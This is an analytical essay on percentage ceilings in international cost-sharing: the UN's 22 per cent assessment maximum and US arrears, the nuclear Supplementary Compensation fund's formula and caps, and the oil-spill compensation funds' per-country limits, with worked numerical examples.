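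Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, spent much of 2000 persuading other governments to accept higher rates. On 23 December, the Assembly lowered the maximum from 25 to 22 per cent and adopted the method of calculation that the UN still uses. Rates rose for South Korea, Brazil and China, among other states. Japan, already paying more than 20 per cent, got a small reduction.

One obstacle was that governments had already written their 2001 budgets without setting aside money for higher bills. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, paid $34 million to cover the difference for that year. The other members have paid the amount above the ceiling ever since.

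The American peacekeeping rate fell from about 30 per cent to about 28, not to the 25 per cent Congress had set as a condition. In 2001 Congress amended the condition to 28.15 per cent and released the $582 million. Other members had insisted that the Assembly could review the lower maximum in the light of American payments, but the Assembly has kept it at 22 per cent in every scale since.

This history fits badly with Olson and Zeckhauser's argument that a large state loses its bargaining power once it has joined. The United States obtained its lower maximum more than fifty years after joining, using its unpaid dues as leverage. Withholding worked partly because the UN could not collect the debt and the other members wanted the money.

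### Peacekeeping and the 25 per cent limit in US law

The separate peacekeeping budget has no equivalent of the 22 per cent maximum. The UN sorts members into levels for this budget. Most rich countries pay their regular rate, while poorer ones receive discounts of up to 90 per cent. The five permanent members of the Security Council, who can each veto a mission, cover the discounts.

In 2026 this raises the five states' combined share from 51.947 to 61.716 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024). Each pays a surcharge of about 18.8 per cent on its regular rate. The United States' share rises from 22 to 26.137 per cent, which is more than its share of world income, and China's rises from 20.004 to 23.766 per cent. For 2025–2027 the five also pay for the special 7.5 per cent discounts the Assembly granted to the Bahamas,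 Bahrain and Saudi Arabia.

In 1994 Congress set its own ceiling, limiting US payments to 25 per cent of UN peacekeeping costs from October 1995. In later years it often raised the limit temporarily so that the government could pay its full share, but since 2017 it has kept the limit at 25 per cent.

The United Nations charged China $9.05 million for the first half of 2026 for the observer force on the Golan Heights, which implies a total of $38.1 million for all members. The American share at the UN's rate is $9.96 million. US law limits the payment to 25 per cent of the total, or $9.52 million, so the government falls about $430,000 short even if it pays the maximum.

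No rule requires other members to cover that shortfall. The UN records it as a debt, the mission has less cash, and countries that supplied troops wait longer for reimbursement. Under the Assembly's maximum, the UN still bills members for the full budget, but the limit set by Congress leaves part of one member's bill unpaid.

How fast the debt grows depends on the gap between the two rates. In 2017 the UN's rate for the United States was about 28.5 per cent and peacekeeping cost roughly $7 billion a year, so the limit added more than $200 million to the debt annually. The gap has since narrowed to 1.1 points. A UN official told the Assembly's budget committee in a United Nations briefing that, by the end of April 2026, the UN had issued $5.3 billion of peacekeeping bills for the year that began in July 2025 and had received $3.8 billion. The limit accounts for about $60 million of the amount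 billed, so most of the $1.5 billion shortfall comes from members paying late or not at all.

### Payments in 2025 and 2026

At the end of September 2025, 57 states still owed $1.87 billion in regular dues, and the United States owed $1.5 billion of that, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*. China owed $192 million on the same date (United Nations, 2025) and paid it a month later. By 1 December, total arrears were $1.586 billion, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025), and 145 of the 193 members had paid for the year in full.

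The position worsened in 2026. The United States paid $160 million in February, after Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". At the end of April, unpaid regular dues came to about $2.8 billion, including bills for the current year. Speaking for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, Uruguay's delegate complained in a United Nations debate that one member owed a disproportionate part of the debt "despite having the capacity to pay".

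An old accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return unspent money to its members as credits, even if they were in arrears and the UN had never received the money. On 30 June the Assembly suspended that practice for four years. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million of its regular budget in January 2027, about 13 per cent of the total. He added that the only real fix was for members to pay in full, and that the regular budget had no cash beyond August.

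The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) reported that in July China still owed about $430 million for the year and that American arrears from earlier years were about $2 billion. The two countries together account for 42 per cent of the budget, so whether the UN could pay its staff in September depended on them.

In August the American government told Congress that it would pay $850 million, with $725 million going to the regular budget and $125 million to operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). By mid-September it had paid the $725 million and $102 million for peacekeeping. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said it still owed $1.312 billion for the regular budget, $2.38 billion for current missions and $528 million for closed ones (Karymova, 2026, *Дюжаррик*). *At United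 Nations, people were fetching shawls* (Hindustan Times, 2026) put the debt of all members later that month at more than $6.5 billion, of which the American total of $4.2 billion would be about two thirds.

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, which contains the organization's one automatic penalty, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. Experts quoted in KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* warned that the United States would have to pay more to keep its vote in January 2027. The penalty gives a large debtor a reason to keep its arrears below the two-year threshold, but not to clear them.

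### China and the maximum

China paid about 1.5 per cent of the regular budget in 2001 and 15.254 per cent in 2022–2024. Its rate then rose by almost a third, to 20.004 per cent, although its share of world income grew by only a tenth. Most of the difference comes from the low-income adjustment. China's income per person, averaged over the two calculations, was $11,683, just below the world average of $11,685. China was above the threshold in the three-year data and had to help pay for poorer states, but it was still below the threshold in the six-year data and received a small reduction.

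The published figures suggest that China has already reached the maximum in one of the two calculations. If the UN had cut only the American rate, every other paying state's rate should have risen by the same 4.4 per cent (78 ÷ 74.7 = 1.044). China's rose by 3.3 per cent and the others' by about 4.8. The most likely explanation is that China reached 22 per cent in the three-year calculation and the UN passed its excess on to the other paying states. China's average of 20.004 per cent would then imply a six-year result of 18.008 per cent. This is an inference, since the Committee counts only one beneficiary of the maximum, but it would explain why China absorbed about 0.22 percentage points less than a proportional share.

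In a hypothetical later scale, the United States would pay 25.3 per cent before the 22 per cent maximum is applied, China 24 per cent and the other 191 members 50.7 per cent. If the maximum applied only to the United States, China would pay 25.1 per cent and the others 52.9 per cent. If it also applied to China, the others would pay 56 per cent. Capping China would add about 3.1 percentage points to their combined share, or $106 million a year at the 2026 budget, and raise each of their bills by nearly 6 per cent. Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France would pay the most.

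That 56 per cent is still less than the 58 per cent the same states pay now. China would reach the maximum through an increase in its own rate, so other members' rates would not jump suddenly. They would lose the further reductions that China's growth would otherwise have given them.

A second member at the maximum would also raise the question of whether that member should help pay for the low-income adjustment. The UN exempts the United States because the later redistribution would pass part of the American contribution back to the poor states that the adjustment is meant to help. If the UN also exempted China, the other countries above the threshold would have to pay for the whole adjustment without the two largest economies.

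China would get no protection for peacekeeping. If its regular rate were 22 per cent and discounts stayed at their present size, its peacekeeping rate would be about 26 per cent, close to the American rate.

China may not reach the ceiling soon. The threshold moves with world income, and a weaker currency or slower growth could put China back below it in both calculations, which would lower its rate. Japan's rate was 20.6 per cent in 2000, slightly higher than China's is now, and has since fallen to 6.93 per cent.

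### Dependence on one payer and capacity to pay

American governments have defended the maximum since 1946 by arguing that an organisation of sovereign states should not depend too heavily on one of them. People with no financial stake have also supported this argument. In 1985 Olof Palme, the prime minister of Sweden, suggested a much lower maximum of around 10 per cent so that no government could use its contribution as a threat.

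The events of 2025 and 2026 support Palme's version better than the American one. Even with a 22 per cent ceiling, one member's unpaid dues brought the UN close to running out of cash. Cutting the American rate from 28 per cent to 22 reduces the loss if the United States stops paying, but the loss is still large enough to threaten the budget.

A ceiling low enough to remove the threat would be expensive for the other members. If the United States and China each paid 10 per cent, the others would have to cover the remaining 80 per cent of the budget. Their bills would rise by 38 per cent, and Japan's rate would go from 6.93 to about 9.6 per cent. The Assembly has shown no interest in such a change.

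The Group of 77 and China are the main opponents of the maximum, which they have long described as a political compromise that contradicts the principle of capacity to pay. The Assembly reaffirms in each resolution on the scale that members should share expenses "broadly according to capacity to pay". The objection is hard to answer on that principle, because the only state that benefits is the richest member, and India and Brazil are among those that make up the difference. Defenders of the maximum can reply that the low-income adjustment already shifts far more of the cost in the other direction. India, for example, pays about a third of what its share of world income would imply.

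China has joined the Group of 77 in criticising the ceiling, even though it would now benefit from the ceiling if its rate rose by another two points.

Some members of the Committee have proposed a new limit to help the countries that pay the most relative to their income. No state's rate could exceed its share of world income by more than, for example, 20 per cent, which would cap Japan's rate at 6.6 per cent. Other members objected that this would cancel part of the relief for poorer states. They said any such safeguard should protect developing countries, with a separate cap for the Group of 77 and China. In June 2025 the Committee put off a decision again, according to the United Nations. The Assembly has asked it for recommendations by the session that opens in September 2027, when members will have to agree on the rates for 2028–2030.

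## A percentage ceiling that shrinks the nuclear compensation fund

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage uses UN assessment rates to set ceilings on its members' contributions. Unlike the UN, it does not charge the amount above a member's ceiling to the other members, so the fund available to accident victims is smaller.

States adopted the convention in 1997, eleven years after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect in 2015. It provides compensation in two layers. The state where the nuclear installation stands, called the host state, must guarantee at least 300 million SDR, about $410 million at the August 2026 rate. The operator, its insurer and the host government can each supply part of that sum. If the guaranteed sum isn't enough, all the members pay public money into an international fund. A host state may register a higher national amount before an accident,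 and the fund then starts paying at that amount.

### The formula in Article IV

Article IV of the treaty, whose text the IAEA circulated in 1998, first charges each member 300 SDR per megawatt of thermal capacity. This is the heat a reactor may legally produce, roughly three times its electrical output, and the treaty counts each megawatt as one unit. The formula then adds 10 per cent to the combined bill and divides that addition among the members in proportion to their UN rates for the year before the accident:

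contribution = 300 × own units + (own UN rate ÷ sum of members' UN rates) × 30 × all members' units

The formula therefore yields 330 SDR for every unit of reactor capacity among the members, and about 91 per cent of the total is based on each member's capacity. A member without reactors owes only the part based on its UN rate, or nothing if it pays the minimum UN rate.

Every member except the host state has a ceiling on its share of the total, equal to its UN rate plus 8 percentage points. A state with a UN rate of 22 per cent, for example, can owe at most 30 per cent. The addition rises to 9 points once the members have 625,000 units between them, and by another point for each further 75,000 units, reaching 14 points at one million.

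### Three members and one accident

Suppose the convention has three members. A has 300,000 units and a UN rate of 22 per cent, B has 100,000 units and 7 per cent, and C has 50,000 units and 3 per cent. Their 450,000 units yield 135 million SDR at 300 SDR each, and the extra 10 per cent brings the total to 148.5 million. A owes 90 million for its reactors and 22/32 of the extra 13.5 million, or 99.28 million in all.

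The ceilings are 30 per cent for A, 15 for B and 11 for C. The amount each state pays depends on where the accident happens, because the host state has no ceiling.

| Million SDR | Formula | Ceiling | Accident in A | Accident in B | Accident in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 99.28 | 44.55 | 99.28 | 44.55 | 44.55 |
| B pays | 32.95 | 22.28 | 22.28 | 32.95 | 22.28 |
| C pays | 16.27 | 16.34 | 16.27 | 16.27 | 16.27 |
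| Fund | 148.50 | – | 137.82 | 93.77 | 83.09 |
| Paid by states other than the host | – | – | 38.54 | 60.82 | 66.83 |

(Some columns differ from their totals by 0.01 because of rounding.)

After an accident in C, the ceilings reduce the fund by 65 million SDR, or 44 per cent of what the formula yields. A would have contributed most of that money. Yet A provides 54 per cent of the money collected, so its 30 per cent ceiling does little to reduce the fund's dependence on A.

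The fund is largest after an accident in A, but only because A then pays its full formula amount towards compensating its own victims. The other states send A 38.5 million SDR, compared with the 66.8 million they send C after an accident there.

These results depend on which total the percentage refers to. Article IV makes the formula "subject to" the ceiling and then measures the ceiling against the total from the formula, so a lawyer could argue that the total should already reflect the ceilings. On that reading, A would pay exactly 30 per cent of the money collected after an accident in C, B would pay 15 per cent, and C's 16.27 million would be the other 55 per cent, so the fund would shrink to 29.6 million SDR.

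In the Federal Register's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014), the US Department of Energy calculated the ceiling on the American contribution as a percentage of the total before any ceiling was applied. For six members with 450,000 units, 307,000 of them American, the formula set the American contribution at $154.3 million. The ceiling reduced it to $68.6 million, which is 30 per cent of the full $228.7 million. The United States would still have provided at least 48 per cent of the money actually collected.

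The department also considered a convention with 30 members and a million units. The American ceiling would then be 36 per cent, or $183 million, which is more than the formula amount. The United States would therefore pay the formula amount of $154.8 million, more than twice its bill with six members, although it had no more reactors. A state at its ceiling therefore pays more as countries with reactors join, but it could also expect more help from abroad after an accident at home.

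The ceiling has a similar effect when a member builds reactors. If A adds a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, the formula total rises by 990,000 SDR. Without a ceiling, A would owe about 962,000 SDR of that. With the ceiling, if the accident is in C, A pays only 297,000 SDR more and B pays 148,500 SDR more. B's payment rises even though it has built nothing, because its own ceiling is a percentage of the same total.

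### Why the negotiators accepted a smaller fund

Countries found it hard to agree on a worldwide fund. Those without reactors saw little reason to pay for damage that would mostly occur in the country with the reactor. Some countries with good safety records did not want to support others with worse ones. According to *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an IAEA commentary by an international group of legal experts, the negotiators also considered American participation essential for raising enough money. They wrote an exception into the treaty so that the United States could join without changing its nuclear liability law.

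The ceiling addressed a related problem, that a few large members would have to provide most of the fund until many countries with reactors joined. The negotiating committee could not settle the issue at its seventeenth session, so delegates had to reconvene and choose among four options to produce a text for the diplomatic conference. At the conference, Belgium, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal proposed removing the ceiling for the host state, and the other delegations agreed. In the example, that exception adds nearly 55 million SDR to the fund after an accident in A but nothing after one in C, whose formula amount is already below its ceiling.

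The timing fits Olson and Zeckhauser's argument that a large state should seek protection before it joins. The ceiling also benefits fairly poor countries with many reactors, because it follows the UN rate and is therefore lower for them than for rich countries with the same capacity. If B and a state with a UN rate of 1 per cent each had 100,000 units, B could owe 15 per cent of the total and the other state at most 9 per cent.

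The UN must redistribute the amount above its maximum because it has a budget to meet. The nuclear fund has no required size, so the amount above its ceiling can go uncollected. The negotiators did have a target, though. The committee's chairman first proposed charging 350 SDR per unit to raise at least 300 million SDR, after allowing for the ceiling and a realistic number of early members. Several delegations thought this was too much, and the chairman reduced the charge to 300 SDR.

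At the lower charge, the members would need about 909,000 units to reach 300 million SDR, even if no state hit its ceiling. The treaty could take effect with five members and 400,000 units, which would yield only 132 million SDR under the formula. The IAEA expected the ceiling to matter only in the early years, but this depended on more countries with large reactor fleets joining.

### Half of the fund is for damage abroad

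Half of the fund is available for damage anywhere in the treaty's area, including the host state. The other half is reserved for damage outside the host state's territory that the first half has not covered.

The United States originally suggested a fund solely for cross-border damage. This appealed to many states without reactors, since they could expect to benefit from it. Some nuclear states objected that it would discriminate between victims according to where they suffered harm. Denmark and Sweden proposed splitting the fund equally between damage at home and damage abroad, with unused money moving between the two halves after ten years. The final rule instead lets foreign victims claim on both halves. At the conference, Belgium tried unsuccessfully to remove the distinction.

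For an accident whose damage stays inside the host state, the rule has almost the same effect as a second coverage limit. If C has such an accident, its victims can receive at most 41.5 million SDR of the 83.1 million. The treaty reduces contributions proportionally when less than the full amount is needed, so A and B would presumably send C only half of what they owed, together about 33 million. After a purely domestic accident in A, the other two states would send only about 19 million SDR, compared with the 300 million or more that A itself must guarantee.

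A host state can remove the restriction by guaranteeing at least 600 million SDR and registering that amount before the accident. The whole fund is then open to victims on both sides of the border. The rule gives states a reason to provide more compensation themselves, but the reward is modest. C would gain at most another 41.5 million SDR by doubling its 300 million SDR guarantee.

Exchange rates can affect whether a state qualifies. The IAEA experts discussed a state that registers the €700 million required by the main European liability treaty, and they took this to be enough to meet the 600 million SDR threshold. But at the May 2020 rate in the same commentary, that threshold was worth about €740 million.

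### The size of the fund today

The United Kingdom, the newest member, deposited its accession in October 2025, and the convention took effect there on 1 January 2026, according to the British government's *Notice of commencement* (2026). The other eleven members are Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Those eleven had about 180 power reactors in 2025, or 43 per cent of the world's operating total, according to the IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). France, China, Russia and South Korea, which all have large fleets, are not members.

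Before the UK joined, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* estimated that the fund would provide about £120 million per accident, including about £6.6 million from the UK. That is roughly 115 million SDR, well under half of the 300 million that the negotiators wanted.

The ceiling probably accounts for part of that gap. The American calculation in 2014 assumed six members with a total of 450,000 units, for which the formula gives 148.5 million SDR. Those six did not include India, the United Arab Emirates or the UK, which all have power reactors. The formula should now yield more than 148.5 million unless the older members have taken a lot of capacity off the list, so a fund of 115 million suggests that at least one large member is at its ceiling.

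The sums looked small from the start for Japan, where the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. In 2015 the TEI Times reported that Japan would contribute up to ¥4 billion and could receive up to ¥7 billion after another accident. Japan would have to guarantee at least ¥47 billion itself.

The British case for joining rested mainly on the treaty's legal rules. Victims must bring their claims against the operator, not its suppliers, and in the courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened. The department expected this to reassure investors and protect British companies that sell to nuclear projects abroad. Industry representatives at the 2025 meeting of members also stressed legal certainty. If governments join for these reasons, a ceiling that shrinks the fund matters little to them, and it makes joining easier for a state with many reactors. Potential victims lose by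 it, but they are not represented at the meetings.

### The 2026 exemption for states without reactors

At the 1997 conference, New Zealand proposed that states without reactors should pay nothing. The proposal lost by 19 votes to 18, with 21 abstentions. On 13 January 2026 the members adopted the same exemption by consensus.

Four of the twelve members had asked for the conference that made the change, and eleven attended. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: the cost should fall more fairly between states with and without reactors, and the liability system can work worldwide only if both kinds of state join. Only three African states had joined, and the Embassy of Ghana's *Ghana signs amendment to the convention on supplementary compensation for nuclear damage*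 describes the duty to pay as a real barrier for developing countries.

The exemption costs almost nothing at present. Benin and Montenegro are the only members without reactors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* calculates that together they would have owed 3,756 SDR, or about £4,000. That is about 0.003 per cent of the fund.

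A larger country would save more. Suppose D, with no reactors and a UN rate of 2 per cent, joins A, B and C. Under the old rule it would owe 2/34 of 13.5 million, or about 794,000 SDR. Under the amendment it owes nothing, but its UN rate still seems to count in the total that the formula divides by. The other members' portions would then fall slightly when D joined, and nobody would pay D's. After an accident in A, the fund would be about 620,000 SDR smaller than if D had stayed out. This reduction is less than half a per cent, which is small in return for wider membership, but the exemption reduces the fund in the same way as the ceiling, by leaving an amount uncollected.

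A country with even one small research reactor does not qualify for the exemption and must pay the part based on its UN rate, because the treaty's definition of a reactor includes research reactors. If D had a 20-megawatt research reactor, it would owe about 800,000 SDR, of which only 6,000 would be the charge for the reactor. Ghana itself is not one of the two members that the British government expects to stop paying.

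The amendment takes effect only when every member has ratified it. Britain had not yet done so when its government laid the amendment before Parliament on 22 April 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Amendment, done at Vienna on 13 January 2026, to the Convention* (2026). The government expected ratification to move quickly because no member had opposed the change.

### Passing the American bill on to suppliers

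The convention requires its members to contribute public money but does not stop them from recovering it from companies. In 2007, before the treaty took effect, the US Congress decided that American nuclear suppliers should cover the country's contribution for most accidents abroad. The U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation* explains that suppliers faced potentially unlimited claims over foreign accidents, and that the convention would protect them by directing those claims to the operator. Congress therefore wanted the suppliers to pay for that protection, and did not want to shift the risk of foreign accidents onto taxpayers.

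If the domestic American scheme for reactors covers an accident, the government uses money from that scheme. For other accidents abroad, suppliers owe nothing until the convention's members call for funds. Each supplier must then pay within 60 days, or in five annual instalments with interest. A supplier that refuses to pay may face a penalty of up to twice its bill.

Dividing the bill among suppliers is harder than dividing the fund among states, because there is no published scale for the risk that a valve or a fuel contract adds to a foreign reactor. Congress told the Department of Energy to write a formula by December 2010 that took into account how much each company had supplied and for what purpose, the danger if it failed, and the hazards of the plant that received it. The department asked for comments in July 2010, and eleven nuclear industry organisations replied. It published a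 proposed rule in December 2014, four years after the deadline.

The Federal Register presents two versions of the formula. One counts the goods and services a company has exported and gives the more safety-critical items twice the weight of the others. The other depends on which part of the nuclear industry a company supplies. Both exclude small suppliers and cap what any one supplier would owe, much as the treaty caps what one state owes.

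A limit per supplier raises the question of who pays the amount above the limit. Under the treaty's ceiling nobody does, and the fund shrinks. Here the total cannot shrink, because the United States owes its contribution to the other members whatever it collects at home. Suppose the American bill is $68.6 million, one company's exports account for 40 per cent of the risk, and the rule limits each company to 20 per cent. The other suppliers or the Treasury would have to pay the other $13.7 million of that company's share. If the Treasury paid, taxpayers would bear part of a cost that Congress wanted to spare them. If the other suppliers paid, companies with a small role in foreign projects would cover part of the bill of a company with a large one.

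The treaty's ceiling helps all of these companies. In the department's six-member example, it reduces the amount that American suppliers would have to share by $85.7 million.

### The fixed layer in the Brussels convention

The older, mainly European arrangement has a shared layer of fixed size. Its members belong to the Paris Convention, which makes nuclear operators liable for accidents, and to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. The 2004 protocol makes €1.5 billion available, and the members jointly provide the last €300 million of it, according to the text from the University of Oregon. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to amend the Convention of 31 january 1963* records that the protocol took effect in January 2022, after a long delay.

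The shared €300 million is roughly twice the size of the worldwide fund, and victims can know the figure before an accident. The members divide it according to their economic output and reactor capacity, and no member's share has a percentage ceiling. Each state can still work out its maximum. A member responsible for a tenth of the €300 million, for example, owes at most €30 million. Under the worldwide convention, a state's maximum changes whenever another country joins or any member opens or closes a reactor.

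When a member of the Brussels layer closes a reactor, the other members take over part of that country's contribution, so the total remains €300 million. In the worldwide fund, closing a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts reduces the total by up to 990,000 SDR.

A fixed amount would be hard to combine with the worldwide convention's ceilings while membership is small. If A, B and C promised 148.5 million SDR and kept ceilings of 30 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B, C would have to provide 81.7 million after an accident on its territory, five times its formula amount. The Brussels members can do without ceilings partly because several of them have large economies or many reactors. The IAEA experts also say that nuclear states tend to accept this kind of solidarity only among countries with comparable safety standards, a condition a regional group can meet more easily than a worldwide one.

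The UK is the only country that belongs to both arrangements. The 2004 protocol lets Brussels members use money from their shared layer to meet their obligations to the worldwide fund, but only once all of them have joined the worldwide convention. Until then, the UK could have to contribute to both after an accident at a British plant. It would owe money only to the worldwide fund after an accident in Canada, and only to the Brussels layer after one in France.

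## Limits per incident and per country in the oil-spill funds

The treaties on tanker spills set a limit on compensation for each incident, and for some years they also capped each country's share of contributions. Unlike the nuclear fund, the oil funds charged the amount above a country's cap to contributors in other countries, so the cap did not reduce victims' compensation.

### Three layers of compensation

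The shipowner pays first. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's owner is liable for oil pollution even if not at fault, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. In return, the owner can normally limit its liability according to the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. The IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) lists the limits as 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each ton above that, up to 89.77 million SDR for a ship of 140,000 tons or more. An owner who causes a spill deliberately or recklessly loses this protection. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

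The 1992 Fund pays when the damage exceeds the owner's limit, the owner has a valid defence, or the owner and its insurer can't pay. It raises the maximum compensation for one spill to 203 million SDR, and the optional Supplementary Fund raises it to 750 million. The 1992 Fund has 123 member states and the Supplementary Fund has 34.

If a 30,000-ton tanker causes damage of 300 million SDR, the owner pays 20.3 million, the 1992 Fund 182.7 million and the Supplementary Fund the last 97 million. If the spill happens in a country outside the Supplementary Fund, nobody pays the last 97 million and each claimant receives about 68 per cent of the claim. India, Singapore and Thailand are outside it, although they are among the largest receivers of oil.

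### Charging the companies that receive oil

Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year pay for both funds, and a government pays in their place only if it has volunteered to. The funds count oil each time a ship unloads it, even if it came from another port in the same country or will leave again by ship. This probably helps explain the large shares of the Netherlands and Singapore, which have major oil ports.

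A country with no such company pays nothing to the 1992 Fund but has the same cover as other members. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), this was true of 38 members in 2024, including Trinidad and Tobago, where the barge *Gulfstream* sank that February. By the end of 2025 the fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million) in compensation, all of it from companies in other countries.

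The Supplementary Fund does set a minimum: it treats every member as receiving at least one million tonnes, and the state pays for any tonnage its companies don't cover. Steamship Mutual's *Oil Pollution Compensation* (2003), an account by one of the shipowners' insurers, calls this a "membership fee". Ten states were below the minimum in 2024, according to the IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024*. If the Supplementary Fund paid its maximum of 547 million SDR for one spill, a state at the minimum would owe only about 616,000 SDR.

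### Japan's share and the two ceilings

The 1992 convention limited the contributions from any one country to 27.5 per cent of the year's total. If the usual rate per tonne produced more than that, every contributor in the country received the same percentage reduction. The fund then increased contributions from all other countries pro rata to collect the full amount its members had decided on. The Supplementary Fund had a similar rule with a ceiling of 20 per cent.

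Japan was the main reason for concern about countries' shares of contributions. The IOPC Funds' levy rates imply that Japanese companies received about 257 million tonnes of oil in 2005. That was roughly 17 per cent of the oil received in the 1992 Fund's member states, but 31.64 per cent of the total for the much smaller Supplementary Fund. Each treaty could take effect once its members received 450 million tonnes a year between them. In a pool of that size, Japanese companies would have paid 57 per cent of the contributions.

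Japan also had a strong bargaining position. In 2003 Steamship Mutual listed combinations of countries that would reach 450 million tonnes. Japan could reach it with only Italy and the Netherlands, but without Japan those two would also need France, the United Kingdom and Spain. As Olson and Zeckhauser would predict, the treaty already contained Japan's protection before Japan joined.

Capping Japan's share at 20 per cent of total contributions would have raised the other members' bills by 87 per cent in a pool of 450 million tonnes of oil. The cost to them fell as more countries joined. The 27.5 per cent ceiling was to end once members received 750 million tonnes in a year, or after five years at most, and the 20 per cent ceiling once they received 1,000 million tonnes in a year, or after ten years at most.

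Neither tonnage was high enough to bring Japan's share below the ceiling. With receipts of 257 million tonnes, Japan's share would have fallen to 27.5 per cent only in a pool of 935 million tonnes, and to 20 per cent only in one of 1,286 million. The ceilings therefore gave Japan a discount for joining early, but that discount could end while its share was still above the ceiling.

The 27.5 per cent ceiling probably ended before its five-year deadline. Judging by the levy rates, members of the 1992 Fund received about 669 million tonnes of oil in 1996 and 886 million in 1997.

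The Supplementary Fund applied its ceiling to only one levy, £1.4 million for administration in 2006. Japanese companies paid about 0.11 pence per tonne and companies elsewhere about 0.20 pence, or 85 per cent more. The ceiling shifted about £163,000 of the levy from Japanese companies to the others. When the fund later refunded part of the levy, it divided the refund in the same proportions.

The ceiling lapsed in 2010, when members' total oil receipts passed 1,000 million tonnes. No member's bill rose at the time, because the fund had no spills to pay for and didn't charge its members again until a levy due in 2018, which had one rate for all countries. Receipts have since fallen to 889 million tonnes, but the ceiling has not returned.

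No country would reach either ceiling on the latest figures. Japan's receipts have fallen by about 45 per cent since 2005, and India now has the largest share of the 1992 Fund.

| Per cent of contributing oil, 2024 | 1992 Fund | Supplementary Fund |
|---|---|---|
| India | 17.27 | not a member |
| Japan | 9.95 | 15.95 |
| South Korea | 9.83 | 15.77 |
| Italy | 6.94 | 11.14 |
| Netherlands | 6.30 | 10.11 |
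| Singapore | 5.67 | not a member |
| Spain | 5.17 | 8.30 |
| Former ceiling | 27.5 | 20 |

If large members left the Supplementary Fund, the remaining members would have no such protection. Without Japan and Italy, for example, South Korea's share would be about 21.6 per cent.

### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and the *Prestige* off north-western Spain in November 2002. The coverage limit for each spill was 135 million SDR, because the increase to 203 million applied only to spills from November 2003 onward.

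A coverage limit affects victims before anyone knows whether the claims will exceed it. If the fund pays early claimants in full and large claims arrive later, it may not have enough left to treat everyone equally. After the *Erika* spill, the 1992 Fund therefore began by paying half of each approved claim, and it did not pay claims in full until 2003. The French state and the oil company Total had agreed to wait until other claimants were paid, which left more for fishermen and hotels.

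Contributors paid £118 million towards the *Erika* claims between 2000 and 2003, and the fund later returned £51.2 million of it. For most claimants, then, the limit delayed compensation without reducing the total they received.

The *Prestige* did much more damage. The fund could initially pay only 15 per cent of each valid claim, a figure also given in the International Trade Centre's *Protocol of 2003 to amend the International Convention*. If the 135 million SDR covered 15 per cent of the expected claims, they came to about 900 million SDR. Such an estimate is deliberately cautious, but Spanish courts later put the damage at well over €1 billion.

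The limit protected contributors from most of this increase. They paid £119 million for the *Prestige*, almost the same as the original levies for the *Erika*. A company that had received 10 million tonnes of oil in 2001 paid about £876,000 in four instalments over ten years.

The *Erika* spill had already led members of the 1992 Fund to set up a working group on the compensation system. EU governments wanted more money for victims. They preferred a worldwide solution, but there was strong pressure for a separate European fund. The conference that created the Supplementary Fund met in May 2003, six months after the *Prestige* spill. In December 2004 Spain became the eighth state to join, which allowed the fund to open three months later. It does not cover spills that happened before then.

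The *Prestige* figures suggest that proration could still be necessary under the present limit of 750 million SDR, although Steamship Mutual had expected this limit to make it unnecessary in the foreseeable future. If claims totalled 900 million SDR, victims would receive about 83 per cent of their claims under this limit, but only about 23 per cent in a country that belongs only to the 1992 Fund.

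### How shipowners agreed to pay more

The Supplementary Fund increased the compensation for large spills without raising the shipowner's limit, so oil companies would have borne the whole increase. The International Group of P&I Associations, whose members insure about 90 per cent of the world's tanker tonnage, responded in 2006 with two voluntary agreements among shipowners.

Under the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA), the owner of a small tanker reimburses the 1992 Fund until the owner has paid 20 million SDR in total. The agreement covers ships of up to 29,548 gross tons, according to the IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026). At that size, an owner's ordinary limit reaches 20 million SDR (4.51 million + 24,548 × 631).

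The Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA) covers tankers of every size. According to Steamship Mutual, owners repay half of what the Supplementary Fund pays. In both cases the fund compensates victims first and recovers the money afterwards, so the coverage limits stay the same.

| Million SDR, for damage of 300 | 5,000-ton tanker | 30,000-ton tanker | 140,000-ton tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
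| Owner's legal liability | 4.5 | 20.3 | 89.8 |
| 1992 Fund pays | 198.5 | 182.7 | 113.2 |
| Supplementary Fund pays | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Owner repays under STOPIA | 15.5 | – | – |
| Owner repays under TOPIA | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
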